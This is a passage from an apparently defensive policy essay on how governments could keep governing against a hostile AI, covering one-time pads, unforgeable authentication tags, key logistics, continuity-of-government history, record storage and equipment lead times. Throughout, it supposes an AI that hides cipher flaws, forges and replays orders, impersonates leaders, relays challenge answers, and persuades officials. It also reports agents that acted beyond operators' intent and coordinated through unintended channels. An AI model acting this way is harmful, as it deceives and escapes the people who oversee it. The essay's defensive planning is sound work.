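They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, so outsiders can't judge how serious the weaknesses are. They also said the findings are no immediate threat to the public. The findings don't affect the "post-quantum" standards of the US standards agency NIST, which rest on different mathematics that should also withstand quantum computers. A country that had finished switching to those standards would be better protected than one that hadn't. But the new standards also depend on problems that are believed to be hard but haven't been proven to be.

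The announcement is good evidence that AI can find flaws in ciphers that people rely on, though it doesn't show that every cipher will be broken. Anthropic and OpenAI reported what they found, but a hostile AI would keep such flaws secret and use them to read messages. For their most important orders, the defenders would want a method whose security doesn't depend on what the enemy can work out.

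### The one-time pad

The one-time pad is such a method. It has existed for about a century, and in the 1940s the American mathematician Claude Shannon proved it secure against unlimited computing power. To encrypt a message, the sender numbers the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25 and adds each letter of the message to the corresponding letter of a shared random key, subtracting 26 if the sum is over 25. The receiver subtracts the key to recover the message.

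| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | H (7) | O (14) | L (11) | D (3) |
| Key | Q (16) | X (23) | B (1) | M (12) |
| Sent | X (23) | L (11) | M (12) | P (15) |

An AI that intercepts XLMP can try all 456,976 possible keys. The key QXBM gives HOLD, SDVL gives FIRE, and each other four-letter message also has exactly one key that gives it. Because all keys were equally likely, the AI can't work out from the letters which of these messages was sent, even with more computing power. It does learn the message's length and the time it was sent.

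The proof requires a key that is random, secret and never reused. If two messages use the same key, subtracting one intercepted text from the other removes the key and leaves the difference between the messages, from which a codebreaker can often recover both messages. In the early 1940s, under pressure from the German advance, Soviet printers produced about 35,000 duplicate pages of key. American and British codebreakers later read all or part of some 3,000 messages.

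Perfect encryption alone doesn't stop an enemy from changing the message. Suppose the AI correctly guesses that XLMP means HOLD. It subtracts HOLD from XLMP and adds FIRE, which gives VFSQ, and sends that on instead. The receiver subtracts the key QXBM from VFSQ and reads FIRE. The AI doesn't need to guess the whole message if it knows where the numbers are, because shifting one digit could turn 2,000 liters of fuel into 9,000.

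### A tag that no amount of computing can forge

To detect changes, the sender can add an authentication tag, a short number that depends on both the message and a secret key. In 1981 Mark Wegman and Lawrence Carter of IBM published a way to make tags that are secure against unlimited computing power. A simple version is:

*t* = *a* × *m* + *b* (mod *p*)

Here *m* is the message as a number, *t* is the tag, and *p* is a prime number that can be public. The secret key is the pair *a* and *b*, which the two sides have chosen at random from 0 to *p* − 1. "Mod *p*" means the remainder after dividing by *p*.

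Suppose *p* = 101, *a* = 17 and *b* = 42, and message 5 in a printed codebook means "keep the bridge open." The sender calculates 17 × 5 + 42 = 127, divides by 101 to get a remainder of 26, and transmits "5, 26." The receiver does the same calculation and accepts the order because the tag, 26, matches.

An AI that has seen "5, 26" now wants to send message 6, "close the bridge." It knows the method and the prime but not the key. Its chance of success is exactly 1 in 101, for these reasons:

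1. The AI knows that 5*a* + *b* = 26 (mod 101). For each of the 101 possible values of *a*, exactly one value of *b* fits. So 101 keys remain, all equally likely.
2. For a different message *m*′, the correct tag is *am*′ + *b*. Replacing *b* with 26 − 5*a* turns this into 26 + *a*(*m*′ − 5).
3. Because 101 is prime and *m*′ − 5 isn't zero, each of the 101 values of *a* gives a different tag.
4. So every tag from 0 to 100 is equally likely to be the right one, and the AI can only guess.

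The right tag for message 6 is 26 + *a*, which is 43 with the real key, but the AI has no reason to prefer 43 to any other number.

One chance in 101 is too high for an important order, but a larger prime reduces it. With *p* = 9,973, the chance is about 1 in 10,000, and every step can be done on an eight-digit pocket calculator. Two such tags with separate keys reduce the chance to about 1 in 99 million. With *p* = 2⁶¹ − 1, which requires a small computer, the chance is about 1 in 2.3 × 10¹⁸.

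A long message has to be split into several numbers. With that last prime, each number can hold 12 letters, so a 50-word order of 250 letters becomes 21 numbers. The sender multiplies the first by *a*, the second by *a*² and so on, then adds the products and *b* together. If orders have a fixed length, a forger would have to guess one of at most 21 solutions to an equation, so the chance of a successful forgery rises to at most 21 in 2.3 × 10¹⁸.

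The proof holds only if the sender uses a new *b* for every message and the receiver stops after a few wrong tags. The sender can keep the same *a*. If the sender reused both 17 and 42 for message 8, the tag would be 77, and the AI could subtract one equation from the other, get 3*a* = 51, and recover the whole key. The limit on wrong tags is needed because, with *p* = 101, an AI could otherwise try all 101 possible tags.

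The receiver should also number each sheet of keys and cross it off after use. Otherwise the AI could record a genuine order and its tag and play them back a week later.

### Printing and delivering the keys

Both methods require two people to have the same secret before they need it. If *n* offices all want to communicate privately with one another, each pair needs its own key, for a total of *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Ten offices need 45 keys, but America's 3,143 counties would need nearly 5 million.

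The table is based on each pair exchanging one encrypted 50-word message in each direction every day. That uses 500 letters of key a day, or about 183 pages a year at 1,000 letters a page, and both sides need a copy.

| Arrangement | Keys | Pages a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every county with every other | 4,937,653 | 1.8 billion |
| Each county with one national office | 3,143 | 1.1 million |
| Counties with their state, and the 50 states with one another | 4,368 | 1.6 million |

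A few printing presses could handle the smaller figures. But a central office can read and forge everything that passes through it, so an AI with one helper there would need no other helpers. Separate offices for each state would limit the damage to one state.

Tagging a message uses much less key than encrypting it. A new *b* for the largest prime above is 19 digits, so two orders a day would use about 14 pages a year. Governments could therefore send many orders in plain language with a tag, and save the pads for messages that have to be secret. A bridge closure, for example, would not need encryption, because a hostile AI would probably learn about it from street cameras anyway.

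Generating the random numbers is harder than printing them. If a clerk could roll and record one letter every two seconds, making a year's key for the national-office arrangement would take about 160 clerks a full year. A factory would instead build devices that turn electrical noise into random numbers, and keep them and the printers off every network. Somebody would have to inspect the devices, since one that the AI had tampered with might produce numbers that only looked random. For decades the CIA secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 100 countries, and weakened many of the machines so that it could read the buyers' messages.

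Couriers would then deliver the pages in sealed packets, but a courier could be bribed or robbed. One remedy is to send two different pads by different routes and have both offices add them together, letter by letter, and use the sum as their pad. Someone who has seen only one of the two pads can't predict the sum, so the AI would have to compromise both couriers.

Digital signatures avoid most of this work. The signer keeps one secret key and publishes a matching one, which anyone can use to check a signature. A government could put its public keys in newspapers, since they don't need to be secret. But these signatures rely on mathematical problems that are hard, not impossible, to solve, as the HAWK finding illustrates. A sensible mobilization might use post-quantum signatures for ordinary business and printed keys for the few hundred offices whose orders could do the most harm.

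### What armies and governments do already

Soldiers have long used paper to check who is on the radio. In a challenge table, both sides hold the same printed grid of random letters. One calls out a row and a column, and the other answers with the letter there. An impostor who guesses has a 1 in 26 chance of being right, or 1 in 676 with two challenges. Armies replace the grid often, because anyone listening learns one more square with each challenge.

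A challenge table has another weakness, which an AI could exploit better than a person could. The AI could call a general while pretending to be the president. When the general issued a challenge, the AI could call the president while pretending to be the general, ask for the same squares, and pass the answer back. The correct answer would show that a genuine person had supplied it, but wouldn't protect what the caller said next. A tag avoids this weakness because it is tied to one message.

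American nuclear orders go through several checks. The president carries a card of codes and must give the right one when a Pentagon officer issues a challenge. The Pentagon then sends a short coded order, which missile crews compare with sealed codes kept in a locked safe. Two officers must turn their launch keys together, using switches too far apart for one person to reach both, and normally a second crew elsewhere must do the same. Codes on paper are easy to lose, however. Hugh Shelton, the top US military officer at the time, later wrote that the president's codes went missing for months around 2000.

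Two-person rules suit many other jobs, such as opening a dam or restarting a data center, as long as the two people get their information from different sources.

A duress word lets someone acting under threat warn the listener without the captor noticing. Britain's wartime sabotage service had its radio operators include a deliberate error in every genuine message, so that leaving it out would serve as a similar warning. When the Germans captured an operator in the Netherlands in 1942 and made him keep transmitting, he left the error out. London ignored the warning and kept sending agents, and the Germans captured more than 50. An office that adopts duress words also needs a rule about what to do when it hears one, and staff who will follow the rule even when the message is otherwise convincing.

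The FBI suggests that families agree on a secret word, which is free. But if an AI can listen to the call, each word works only once, so a family would need a list of them.

Meeting in person rules out cloned voices, and two offices would have to exchange their first keys this way. It is too slow for an air raid warning but reasonable for an order that nobody can undo, such as wiping a hospital's computers. The AI could still send a human helper with forged papers, so strangers would need an introduction from somebody who knew them both, or a photograph that the office had printed before the crisis.

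### When the order is genuine but the official has been misled

All these checks establish who sent an order, but not whether the sender had good reasons. In 1973 Harold Hering, a US Air Force major training to launch nuclear missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training and later discharged him. The codes he was learning to check couldn't show whether the president was sane. Codes also can't show whether an AI has fed a president false radar data or talked a governor into a bad decision.

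AI is already very good at persuading people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy on a scale of 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and were paid to prepare. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more. Among people who started out opposed, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI ended up in favor, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

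AI was also better than professional fundraisers at persuading people to donate. After chatting with one or the other, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased donations by more than three times as much as the fundraisers did.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage came from the amount of information it could supply. It wrote nearly 300 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

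When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline is somewhat reassuring for elections, but less so for orders, because an official only has to stay persuaded until the order goes out.

The participants were paid volunteers discussing public policy with strangers. Officials have advisers, know more and have more to lose. The AI still had an advantage among people who knew more about the issue, though a somewhat smaller one. Nobody has tested whether an AI could persuade officials to release a fuel reserve or stand down an army. An AI that had been a minister's trusted assistant for years might also be more persuasive than a stranger in a 14-minute chat.

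One of the experiments suggests that slowing an AI's communication is a partial defense. When limited to about 50 words every minute and a half, the AI did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. A Morse operator is slower still, so an official who received outside advice only by radio or on paper would not be flooded with claims. The defense is only partial because the slowed AI was still as persuasive as a well-coached expert.

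Before any order that can't be reversed, governments could also require a waiting period and the agreement of a second official who hadn't relied on the same advisers or the same AI. A waiting period is dangerous, though, when drones are already in the air.

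## How governments have planned to keep governing after losing infrastructure

A code can show that an order came from the governor's office, but not who should be running that office if the governor is dead, missing or under an AI's influence. Governments began planning seriously for this when a nuclear attack could destroy a capital in minutes. This planning, called continuity of government, requires five things. The first is a line of succession, so that everyone knows who takes over. The second is authority delegated in advance, so that officials can act when nobody above them answers. The third is places for them to work, and the fourth is records of who owns property, who is owed a pension and who may vote. The fifth is that other people believe these officials and obey them.

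### Cold War designs

The United States built bunkers inside Raven Rock Mountain in Pennsylvania for its military command and at Mount Weather in Virginia for civilian agencies. It hid another for Congress under the Greenbrier, a hotel in West Virginia. Garrett Graff's history *Raven Rock* (2017) describes these and many smaller relocation sites.

A 1947 US law set the order of succession after the vice president, starting with the Speaker of the House. President Eisenhower secretly gave a few people, mostly businessmen, letters putting them in charge of emergency agencies. Frank Stanton, the president of the broadcaster CBS, would have run communications. The Black Vault's *Federal Emergency Plan D / Presidential Emergency Action Documents (PEADs)* describes two plans from the 1950s. Mobilization Plan C covered the three weeks before a nuclear war, and Plan D-Minus covered the aftermath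 of a devastating attack, with or without warning. A hostile AI that stayed hidden until it was ready would leave defenders in a situation like the one Plan D-Minus covered.

Presidents also keep secret draft orders that need only a signature. *New Documents Illuminate the President's Secret, Unchecked Emergency Powers* (2022), by the Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, pieces together some of their contents from about 500 pages of records. The government withheld another 6,000 pages. There were 56 such orders by 2008, and at least one would have used a wartime law that lets the president close or take over "any facility or station for wire communication." A president might claim that this law covers the internet. An order to shut down American networks may therefore already be drafted, although the officials in RAND's exercise weren't sure what the government could shut off.

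Britain's Government War Book set out which departments would do what, and in what order, as the country moved from peace to war. Allison (2026), in *War Books to be rewritten by the end of this year*, dates it to before the First World War and says it covered measures such as requisitioning ships, imposing censorship and dispersing the government. The National Archives' *Cabinet Office*, a catalog entry for the surviving copies, adds that every department had to keep its own war book. Planners assumed that Parliament would pass a new emergency powers bill as soon as a war began.

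If London were destroyed, Britain planned to split into 12 regions, each under a cabinet minister with wide powers. The ministers would have worked from bunkers with military officers, police chiefs and judges, according to Futurismic's *The War Book* (2009). Britain had appointed regional commissioners in the Second World War, but never had to let them govern alone.

### What the exercises found

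From 1954 to 1961, the United States held a yearly exercise called Operation Alert. In 1955, Eisenhower and about 15,000 federal employees left Washington for relocation sites. During the exercise, he surprised his officials by declaring nationwide martial law, which their plans had not provided for. They argued afterward about whether the law allowed it and whether the army could have enforced it. After the 1956 exercise, Eisenhower warned his cabinet that survivors of a real attack would be too dazed to follow such orderly plans, and that the government might end up running soup kitchens.

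Some citizens and local governments refused to take part in civil defense drills. Pacifists in New York stayed outdoors when the sirens sounded and everyone was supposed to take shelter, and by 1960 hundreds of people were joining them. In 1982, the British government called off a large civil defense exercise, Hard Rock, because many local councils wouldn't take part. Those councils would have had to carry out ministers' orders in a real war.

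Other exercises tested only decision-making at the top of government. In Exercise Felstead, British officials acted out the cabinet's discussions during a crisis. This was good practice for making decisions, but it couldn't test whether those decisions would reach local governments.

### September 11, 2001

The attacks of September 11 tested such plans in the United States, even though the hijackers left the government's networks alone. Vice President Dick Cheney directed the response from a shelter under the White House while President George W. Bush flew between air bases. The official inquiry, the 9/11 Commission, found that Bush couldn't keep a telephone line open to Cheney. Cheney passed on permission to shoot down hijacked airliners, but the staff who received it at an air defense center in New York State didn't relay it to their fighter pilots because they weren't sure what the pilots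 should do with it. After the last hijacked plane had crashed, other fighters took off near Washington on instructions from the Secret Service, outside the military chain of command.

The line of succession stayed intact throughout September 11, 2001, and helicopters took leaders of Congress to Mount Weather. But communication failed between the officials who held lawful authority and the people who had to carry out their orders. Afterward, President Bush kept about a hundred senior officials working in rotation at secret sites. The Washington Post revealed this in March 2002, and some leaders of Congress said nobody had told them.

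### Ukraine in 2022

When Russia invaded on February 24, 2022, Ukraine's parliament met that morning to approve martial law. President Volodymyr Zelensky stayed in Kyiv, while the speaker of parliament, next in line to replace him, stayed somewhere else. Some ministries moved staff to the west of the country. The next evening Zelensky filmed himself in the street outside his office with his closest officials to show that they hadn't fled.

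Ukrainians believed Zelensky's street video, and that trust probably helped the government more than any bunker. Three weeks later, hackers released a fake video in which Zelensky told his soldiers to surrender. It was crude and fooled few people, but a hostile AI could make a much better one. A government fighting such an AI would need printed codes and people who knew one another to show that its messages were real.

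Ukraine also moved government records to cloud servers abroad. Until then, the law had kept most government data on servers inside the country, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Out of a war zone and into the cloud* (2022). Amazon's *Safeguarding Ukraine’s data to preserve its present and build its future* credits the move to a law that parliament passed a week before the invasion. The law firm Baker McKenzie noticed that this law's wording seemed to forbid processing protected personal data abroad. Parliament then passed another law, under martial law, that let public bodies use foreign cloud servers. If a country left such a legal question until an enemy had cut its networks, its parliament might be unable to meet to settle it.

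Ukraine's transfer of government data to Amazon began with a paper list of applications drawn up over lunch at its embassy in London. The Stack reports that within 48 hours Amazon had brought three rugged storage units from Dublin through Poland into Ukraine. Officials loaded the data onto them. According to dev.ua's *Foreign providers have provided state registries with access to the cloud*, foreign companies eventually provided 10 million gigabytes of backup storage, and Diia, the app Ukrainians use for official documents, copied its data to Amazon every day.

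### Where to keep the records

Ukraine kept its data on servers abroad because, as its digital minister explained, "Russian missiles can't destroy the cloud" (quoted in Nextgov's *Ukraine Tech Chief*, 2022). Drones have since wrecked Amazon's data centers in the Gulf, but Ukraine's choice was right against Russia, which couldn't strike the data centers holding Ukraine's data without attacking a NATO country.

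Keeping records in the cloud could be a bad choice against a hostile AI. The AI might be running in the same data centers, or able to alter the records without anyone noticing. Even if the AI hadn't compromised the cloud, defenders might have shut it down or cut the cables to it. The earlier steps would still work, because a paper list and a box of drives don't need a network.

In 2007 a cyberattack shut down government, bank and media websites in Estonia when the country had no paper backup, according to Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*. Estonia later set up a "data embassy", which consists of its own servers in a high-security data center in Luxembourg. The agreement dates from 2017 and the plan covers ten strategic datasets, according to e-Estonia (2020). The servers have the same immunity as a physical embassy. In Estonian World's *Estonia to open the world’s first data embassy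 in Luxembourg*, an Estonian official said private clouds were unsuitable because the state wanted full control and jurisdiction. The OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation (OPSI) notes that Estonia should be able to run critical services from such a site, as well as store copies there.

Estonia's ownership of the servers in its Luxembourg data embassy would help against a hostile AI, since Estonia could decide for itself when to disconnect them. The servers' legal immunity wouldn't stop an AI from breaking in, and it could make a copy of the AI harder to find. DW's *World's first 'data embassy'* reports that officials of the host country may not access the data, so Luxembourg's police couldn't search the servers unless Estonia agreed.

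Microfilm avoids all this. It holds tiny photographs of pages, and anyone with a lamp and a strong lens can read them. Estonia has about 1.37 million people. With one line each for name, identity number and address, and 50 lines to a page:

1,370,000 ÷ 50 = 27,400 pages

A standard reel holds about 2,500 pages, so 11 reels would hold the whole register, and every county could keep a set. But microfilm suits only a small selection of records. At 3,000 characters a page, Ukraine's 10 million gigabytes of storage would fill more than a billion reels. The film also starts going out of date the day it is made.

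| Where the records are | What could still reach them | Main weakness against a hostile AI |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign commercial cloud | Missiles, in a wider war | The AI may be there too; useless without networks |
| Data embassy | The same | The same if it is online; the host can't inspect it |
| Drives kept offline at home | Fire, theft, bombing | Need a clean computer to read them |
| Microfilm or paper | Fire, damp, theft | Slow to search; holds only the essentials |

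A government could sensibly use several of these. If it suspected that the AI had changed the computer records, it could also check them against the film.

### Letting local officials act alone

The Nordic countries plan for losing contact with their capitals. Under what they call total defense, civilian organizations have wartime duties alongside the army, and whoever runs a service in peacetime keeps running it in war. Sweden's 290 municipalities would still be responsible for water, schools and care of the elderly. Above them are six civil areas, each under a county governor who should be able to continue working if contact with Stockholm is lost.

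On the day Germany invaded Norway in 1940, Vidkun Quisling declared himself head of the government on the radio and told Norwegians to stop resisting. Because of that experience, Norway issued standing instructions in 1949 for officers to fight an invader without waiting for orders, and to treat any order to surrender issued in the government's name as false. Sweden tells all its households something similar. Such a rule requires almost no resources, and no forger can talk people out of it, however well they imitate a leader's voice. But it would also stop people from obeying a genuine order to stand down.

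Sweden has not tested its modern system in a war, and the nearest recent test, the Covid-19 pandemic, went badly. The country's official inquiry attributed the many deaths among elderly people in care partly to fragmented responsibility.

Independent regions also bring a new risk against an AI. Suppose Britain had 12 regional governments, and an AI had a one-in-ten chance of deceiving, bribing or impersonating each of them, independently of the others. The chance of losing all twelve would be one in a trillion. The chance of losing at least one would be:

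1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72 percent

One surviving region is enough to keep governing after a bombing, but during an attack by a hostile AI, regions also need to know which other regions to stop trusting. The AI could also jam a region's communications to make it think the capital had fallen. Regional powers should therefore cover jobs such as handing out food and closing networks, but not starting a war with a neighboring country.

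### The revival of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 the White House ordered a review of American continuity policy and told state and local governments to take more responsibility for preparedness. Britain is rewriting its War Books, last updated in 2004, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026). The minister for the armed forces promised to finish the rewrite by the end of 2026. An exercise called Albiston Shadow will test the new version in 2027. Langford's *Britain’s biggest home defence drill named Albiston Shadow* (2026) reports that the exercise will be the largest of its kind in decades.

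The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) finds most current British plans out of date because they deal with one emergency at a time. This limitation matters more than the age of the documents, because power cuts, cyberattacks and water failures could happen at once in a war with an AI.

### Leaders first, and in secret

In his subtitle, Graff accuses the American government of planning "to Save Itself—While the Rest of Us Die." The government built a bunker for Congress but never built public shelters on a comparable scale. Defenders of the plans rightly reply that people who survive an attack need somebody with lawful authority to distribute food, command the army and make peace, but this doesn't explain why the public should get so much less protection. Finland has shelter space for about 4.8 million of its 5.6 million people. In *Action stations*, Driscoll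 (2026) complains that the British government launched its advice campaign for households four and a half years after Russia put its nuclear forces on alert.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because local officials can't practice a plan they have never seen. In 1964 officials held fewer than 100 copies of the British War Book, according to the encyclopedia article *Government War Book*. Subterranea Britannica's *Target Dover* describes a regional bunker at Dover Castle whose existence activists had exposed in the 1960s. The government later abandoned the bunker and kept the abandonment secret for years.

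A government needs to protect the addresses, keys and names of key staff in its continuity plan, but not the line of succession or the list of things a town should do if it hears nothing for a week. The usual objection to publishing any of the plan is that an enemy would exploit it, and a hostile AI would certainly read it. But an AI might also steal a secret plan, and then only the citizens would be ignorant of it.

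Emergency powers are the most serious objection to these plans. Early US draft orders allowed the president to detain "dangerous persons" and censor the news, and the Brennan Center found signs that a draft order suspending the right to challenge detention in court was still under revision in 2008. It found no evidence that the Bush administration had consulted Congress. An AI that had deceived or replaced a president's advisers could easily exploit such orders, because they need only the president's signature.

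Some emergency powers have to exist before a crisis, or leaders will improvise them, as Eisenhower did in 1955. Britain's plan to put a bill before Parliament was better than a secret order, although members voting under threat of nuclear attack would hardly have examined it closely. Parliament could instead debate a draft in peacetime. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists a "power to stop" an AI among the gaps in British law, and the draft could include it. The law could also make every emergency order expire after a few weeks unless legislators met in person to renew it.

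### Whether any plan names an AI as the enemy

No published government plan appears to treat an AI as an enemy in war. China comes closest to planning for AI emergencies. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The Strategist, an Australian policy site, calls China the first country to prepare explicitly for AI incidents at the national level. But listing AI incidents as something to monitor falls far short of providing instructions for governing without networks.

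British ministers have said that an official register of AI risks includes loss of control, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A House of Lords Library briefing quotes the head of MI5, the domestic security service, as saying in October 2025 that agencies should be thinking now about AI systems that might evade human control. The government commissioned a RAND study, Somani, Friedman and colleagues' *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), which recommends agreeing on the signs of such an incident and having developers prepare containment measures in advance.

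The subject became less hypothetical in the summer of 2026, when AI agents in several tests acted beyond what their operators intended. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) reports that in one case hundreds of agents coordinated for days through channels nobody had meant them to have. Narayan, the minister for AI, said that ordinary security measures would almost certainly have prevented these incidents. He also announced £115 million for two programs, one on biological risks from AI and one to build a government team to respond to incidents with AI agents. The new War Books may cover what such a team would do if it lost, but they are classified, as is the scenario for Albiston Shadow.

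## What would have to be produced, and how long it takes

A revised War Book can put a named official in charge of a hospital's fuel and radio, but only if someone has already bought them. Order books and production figures from 2025 and 2026 show roughly how long such goods take to arrive in peacetime. Deliveries would probably take longer in a war with a hostile AI, because suppliers might have no networks or reliable power.

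### Weapons

Most of the weapons that past war economies turned out in huge numbers are now slow to make.

| Weapon | Recent output | Time from order to first delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Abrams tank | Perhaps a dozen a month, mostly rebuilt from old hulls | 33 months for Poland's 2022 order |
| F-35 fighter | 191 in 2025 | Three years or more |
| 155-millimeter shell | 36,000 a month in the United States | Months from a running line |
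| Patriot interceptor, newest type | About 650 a year | About two and a half years |
| THAAD interceptor, for ballistic missiles | 96 a year | About two and a half years |
| Tomahawk cruise missile | Fewer than 200 a year | 34 months |
| Interceptor drone | More than 900 a day in Ukraine, December 2025 | Weeks |

The missile figures come from Park's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington.

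Shells are simpler than missiles, but the United States has struggled to make enough. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the US Army set out to raise production of its standard shell from about 14,000 a month to just over 100,000 by October 2025. It had reached only 36,000 by March 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026). A new $469 million plant in Texas accounted for nearly half the shortfall. The contractor was supposed to make 30,000 shell bodies a month there but hadn't made any that met the specifications. The Army had accepted an unproven process because machines for it were already available. An established plant in Pennsylvania was making its planned 21,000 a month. During the Second World War, American factories averaged more than five million artillery and tank rounds of all sizes a month.

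Guns and tank ammunition have similar problems. The Pentagon is concerned that the government's only plant for howitzer barrels can't keep up with demand (Peck, 2026, *US Army seeks manufacturers for 155mm howitzer barrels amid boost in demand*). *Production delays snag the US Army’s new 120mm tank shell* (Peck, 2026) reports that the shell's contractor had delivered 1.5 percent of the rounds due between 2021 and 2026.

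*DOD Munitions*, a November 2026 report by GAO, Congress's auditors, found that the Pentagon has no overall plan linking production to what it needs, and that the army didn't base its increase in shell production on the total requirement. More factories wouldn't solve this problem, and a government arming against an AI could easily make the same mistake. It would know how to order shells but might never have worked out how many hand pumps its people would need.

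Interceptor drones are much faster to produce. Ukraine nearly reached its target of 1,000 a day within six months of setting it. Small workshops assemble them from commercial motors, cameras and batteries, many of them Chinese, so production would suffer if imports stopped. The Pentagon has signed agreements for low-cost missiles that it expects to receive sooner than more complex ones, according to CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* The planned increase in Patriot production to 2,000 a year will take until 2030.

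### Bidding against data centers

Large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity between power stations, long-distance lines and cities, take as long to arrive as tanks. Before the pandemic, they typically took 7 to 14 months (Fayyaz, *24+ Month Lead Times*, 2026). By mid-2025, the average wait in the United States was 128 weeks, or 144 weeks for the type that connects a power station to the grid, according to a survey by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie reported in Power Magazine. ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026) reports waits of up to four years for high-capacity units. Switchgear, the breakers and switches that control the flow of power, took an average of 44 weeks (Wood Mackenzie, *Making the connection*, 2025).

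More money wouldn't shorten these waits quickly. Making transformers takes skilled manual labor, and each utility orders its own design (Gordon, 2026, *A Transformer Shortage Threatens the Age of Electricity*). Only one American company makes the special steel for transformer cores. Hitachi Energy planned to start building a $528 million transformer factory in Mississippi in late 2026, but production won't begin until 2029 (Kowalski, 2026, *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029*). Gordon expects the shortage to last through 2030.

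Johns Hopkins University researchers expect data centers to cause up to two-thirds of the coming American shortfall in grid equipment, according to *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026). If demand stays high, the country will be almost 15 percent short of transformers over the next four years, or about 25 percent short if trade is also disrupted. If demand grows only modestly, there should be enough. The lead researcher, Yury Dvorkin, says utilities have to outbid developers who "can pay a premium for speed," as quoted in *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026).

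The wait for gas turbines is longer still. In July 2026, the American manufacturer GE Vernova had 116 gigawatts of turbines on order or reserved and was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, 2026). Its chief executive had told investors in January to expect shipments in the "high teens" of gigawatts for the year (call transcript, MarketBeat, 2026). At that rate, the backlog would take about six years to fill. Jaffe (2026) reports another 104 gigawatts on order at Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi. About a fifth of GE Vernova's gas equipment customers are data center operators, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026), and the company expected its average price per kilowatt to rise by nearly 50 percent in a year.

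The wait for a diesel generator depends on its size. Large ones for data centers can take 107 weeks, according to Hunterbrook, a news site whose publisher may invest in the companies it covers. Equipment World reports that demand from data centers helped the generator maker Cummins achieve record results. But *Generator Lead Times in 2026*, a guide from the dealer Global Power Supply, quotes 12 to 26 weeks for generators of 25 to 400 kilowatts, which are big enough for many waterworks, clinics and town halls. Pumping drinking water from wells for a million people takes only about 170 kilowatts, so defenders could avoid the worst of the competition with data centers by buying small generators.

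American law already lets the president move defense orders to the front of a factory's queue, so the government wouldn't have to bid in an emergency. But the law doesn't bind factories in Mexico or South Korea, and Gordon notes that imports make up most of the American transformer supply.

Defenders could also take equipment from data centers they had shut down. If a third of the 15.7 gigawatts at the 99 large sites Epoch AI lists had diesel backup, the sites would have about 2,000 generators of 2.5 megawatts each. Crews with cranes and heavy trucks could move a generator to a hospital in days. The transformers would be much harder to reuse, because the largest weigh hundreds of tonnes and might be the wrong voltage.

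### What to order

The table lists the main goods, plus the trained people. The times for items not discussed above are rough estimates for large peacetime orders.

| Item | Purpose | Cases it serves | Lead time | Can ordinary factories make it? | Can they work without networks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large transformers | Rebuild a damaged grid | Armed, proxy | 2–4 years | No | Partly; design and testing use computers |
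| Switchgear | Isolate and reconnect parts of the grid | Known-site, dispersed, armed | About 44 weeks | No | Partly |
| Small diesel generators | Power waterworks, clinics and radios | Dispersed, armed | 12–26 weeks | Engine and truck plants could | While stored parts last |
| Diesel fuel | Run generators and trucks | Dispersed, armed | Days from a depot; months to add tanks | No | With difficulty |
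| Shortwave radios | Reach other towns and the government | All four | Months | Electronics plants could | Yes, if they have the chips |
| Field telephones and wire | Connect offices within a town | All four | Months | Yes | Yes |
| Manuals, maps, ledgers and forms | Run services on paper | All four | Days to print, months or years to write | Yes | Yes, on older presses |
| Printed keys | Prove that an order is genuine | All four | Weeks | Yes, under guard | Yes, and they should |
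| Hand pumps | Supply water without electricity | Dispersed, armed | Months, plus drilling | Yes | Yes |
| Chlorine compounds | Make water safe | Dispersed, armed | Weeks | No | Partly |
| Grain and canned food | Feed people during a shutdown | Dispersed, armed | Up to a year, until the next harvest | Yes | Mills and canneries mostly could |
| Manual valves and non-digital controllers | Run plants without trusting software | All four | Months | Machine shops can make valves | Mostly |
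| Interceptor drones | Stop attack drones | Armed, proxy | Weeks | Yes, with imported parts | Assembly yes, parts less so |
| Air defense and long-range missiles | Protect cities and hit distant factories | Armed, proxy | 2–3 years | No | No |
| Trained people | Operate all of this | All four | A week to four years | Schools and employers train them | Yes |

Many of the simpler goods have old designs that nobody owns. The India Mark II, a hand pump developed with UNICEF's help in the 1970s, is in the public domain, and workshops in several countries make it. Relief workers plan on one hand pump for up to 500 people. A million people would therefore need at least 2,000 pumps, each with its own well, which usually costs more than the pump.

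Trained people are the hardest resource to obtain at short notice. A beginner can learn to send a spoken message by shortwave in a week, but reaching a useful speed in Morse takes months. An American apprentice needs about four years to qualify as a power line worker. A country could draw on retired workers and amateur radio operators, but only if someone had kept a list of them, preferably on paper.

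### Stocks and flows

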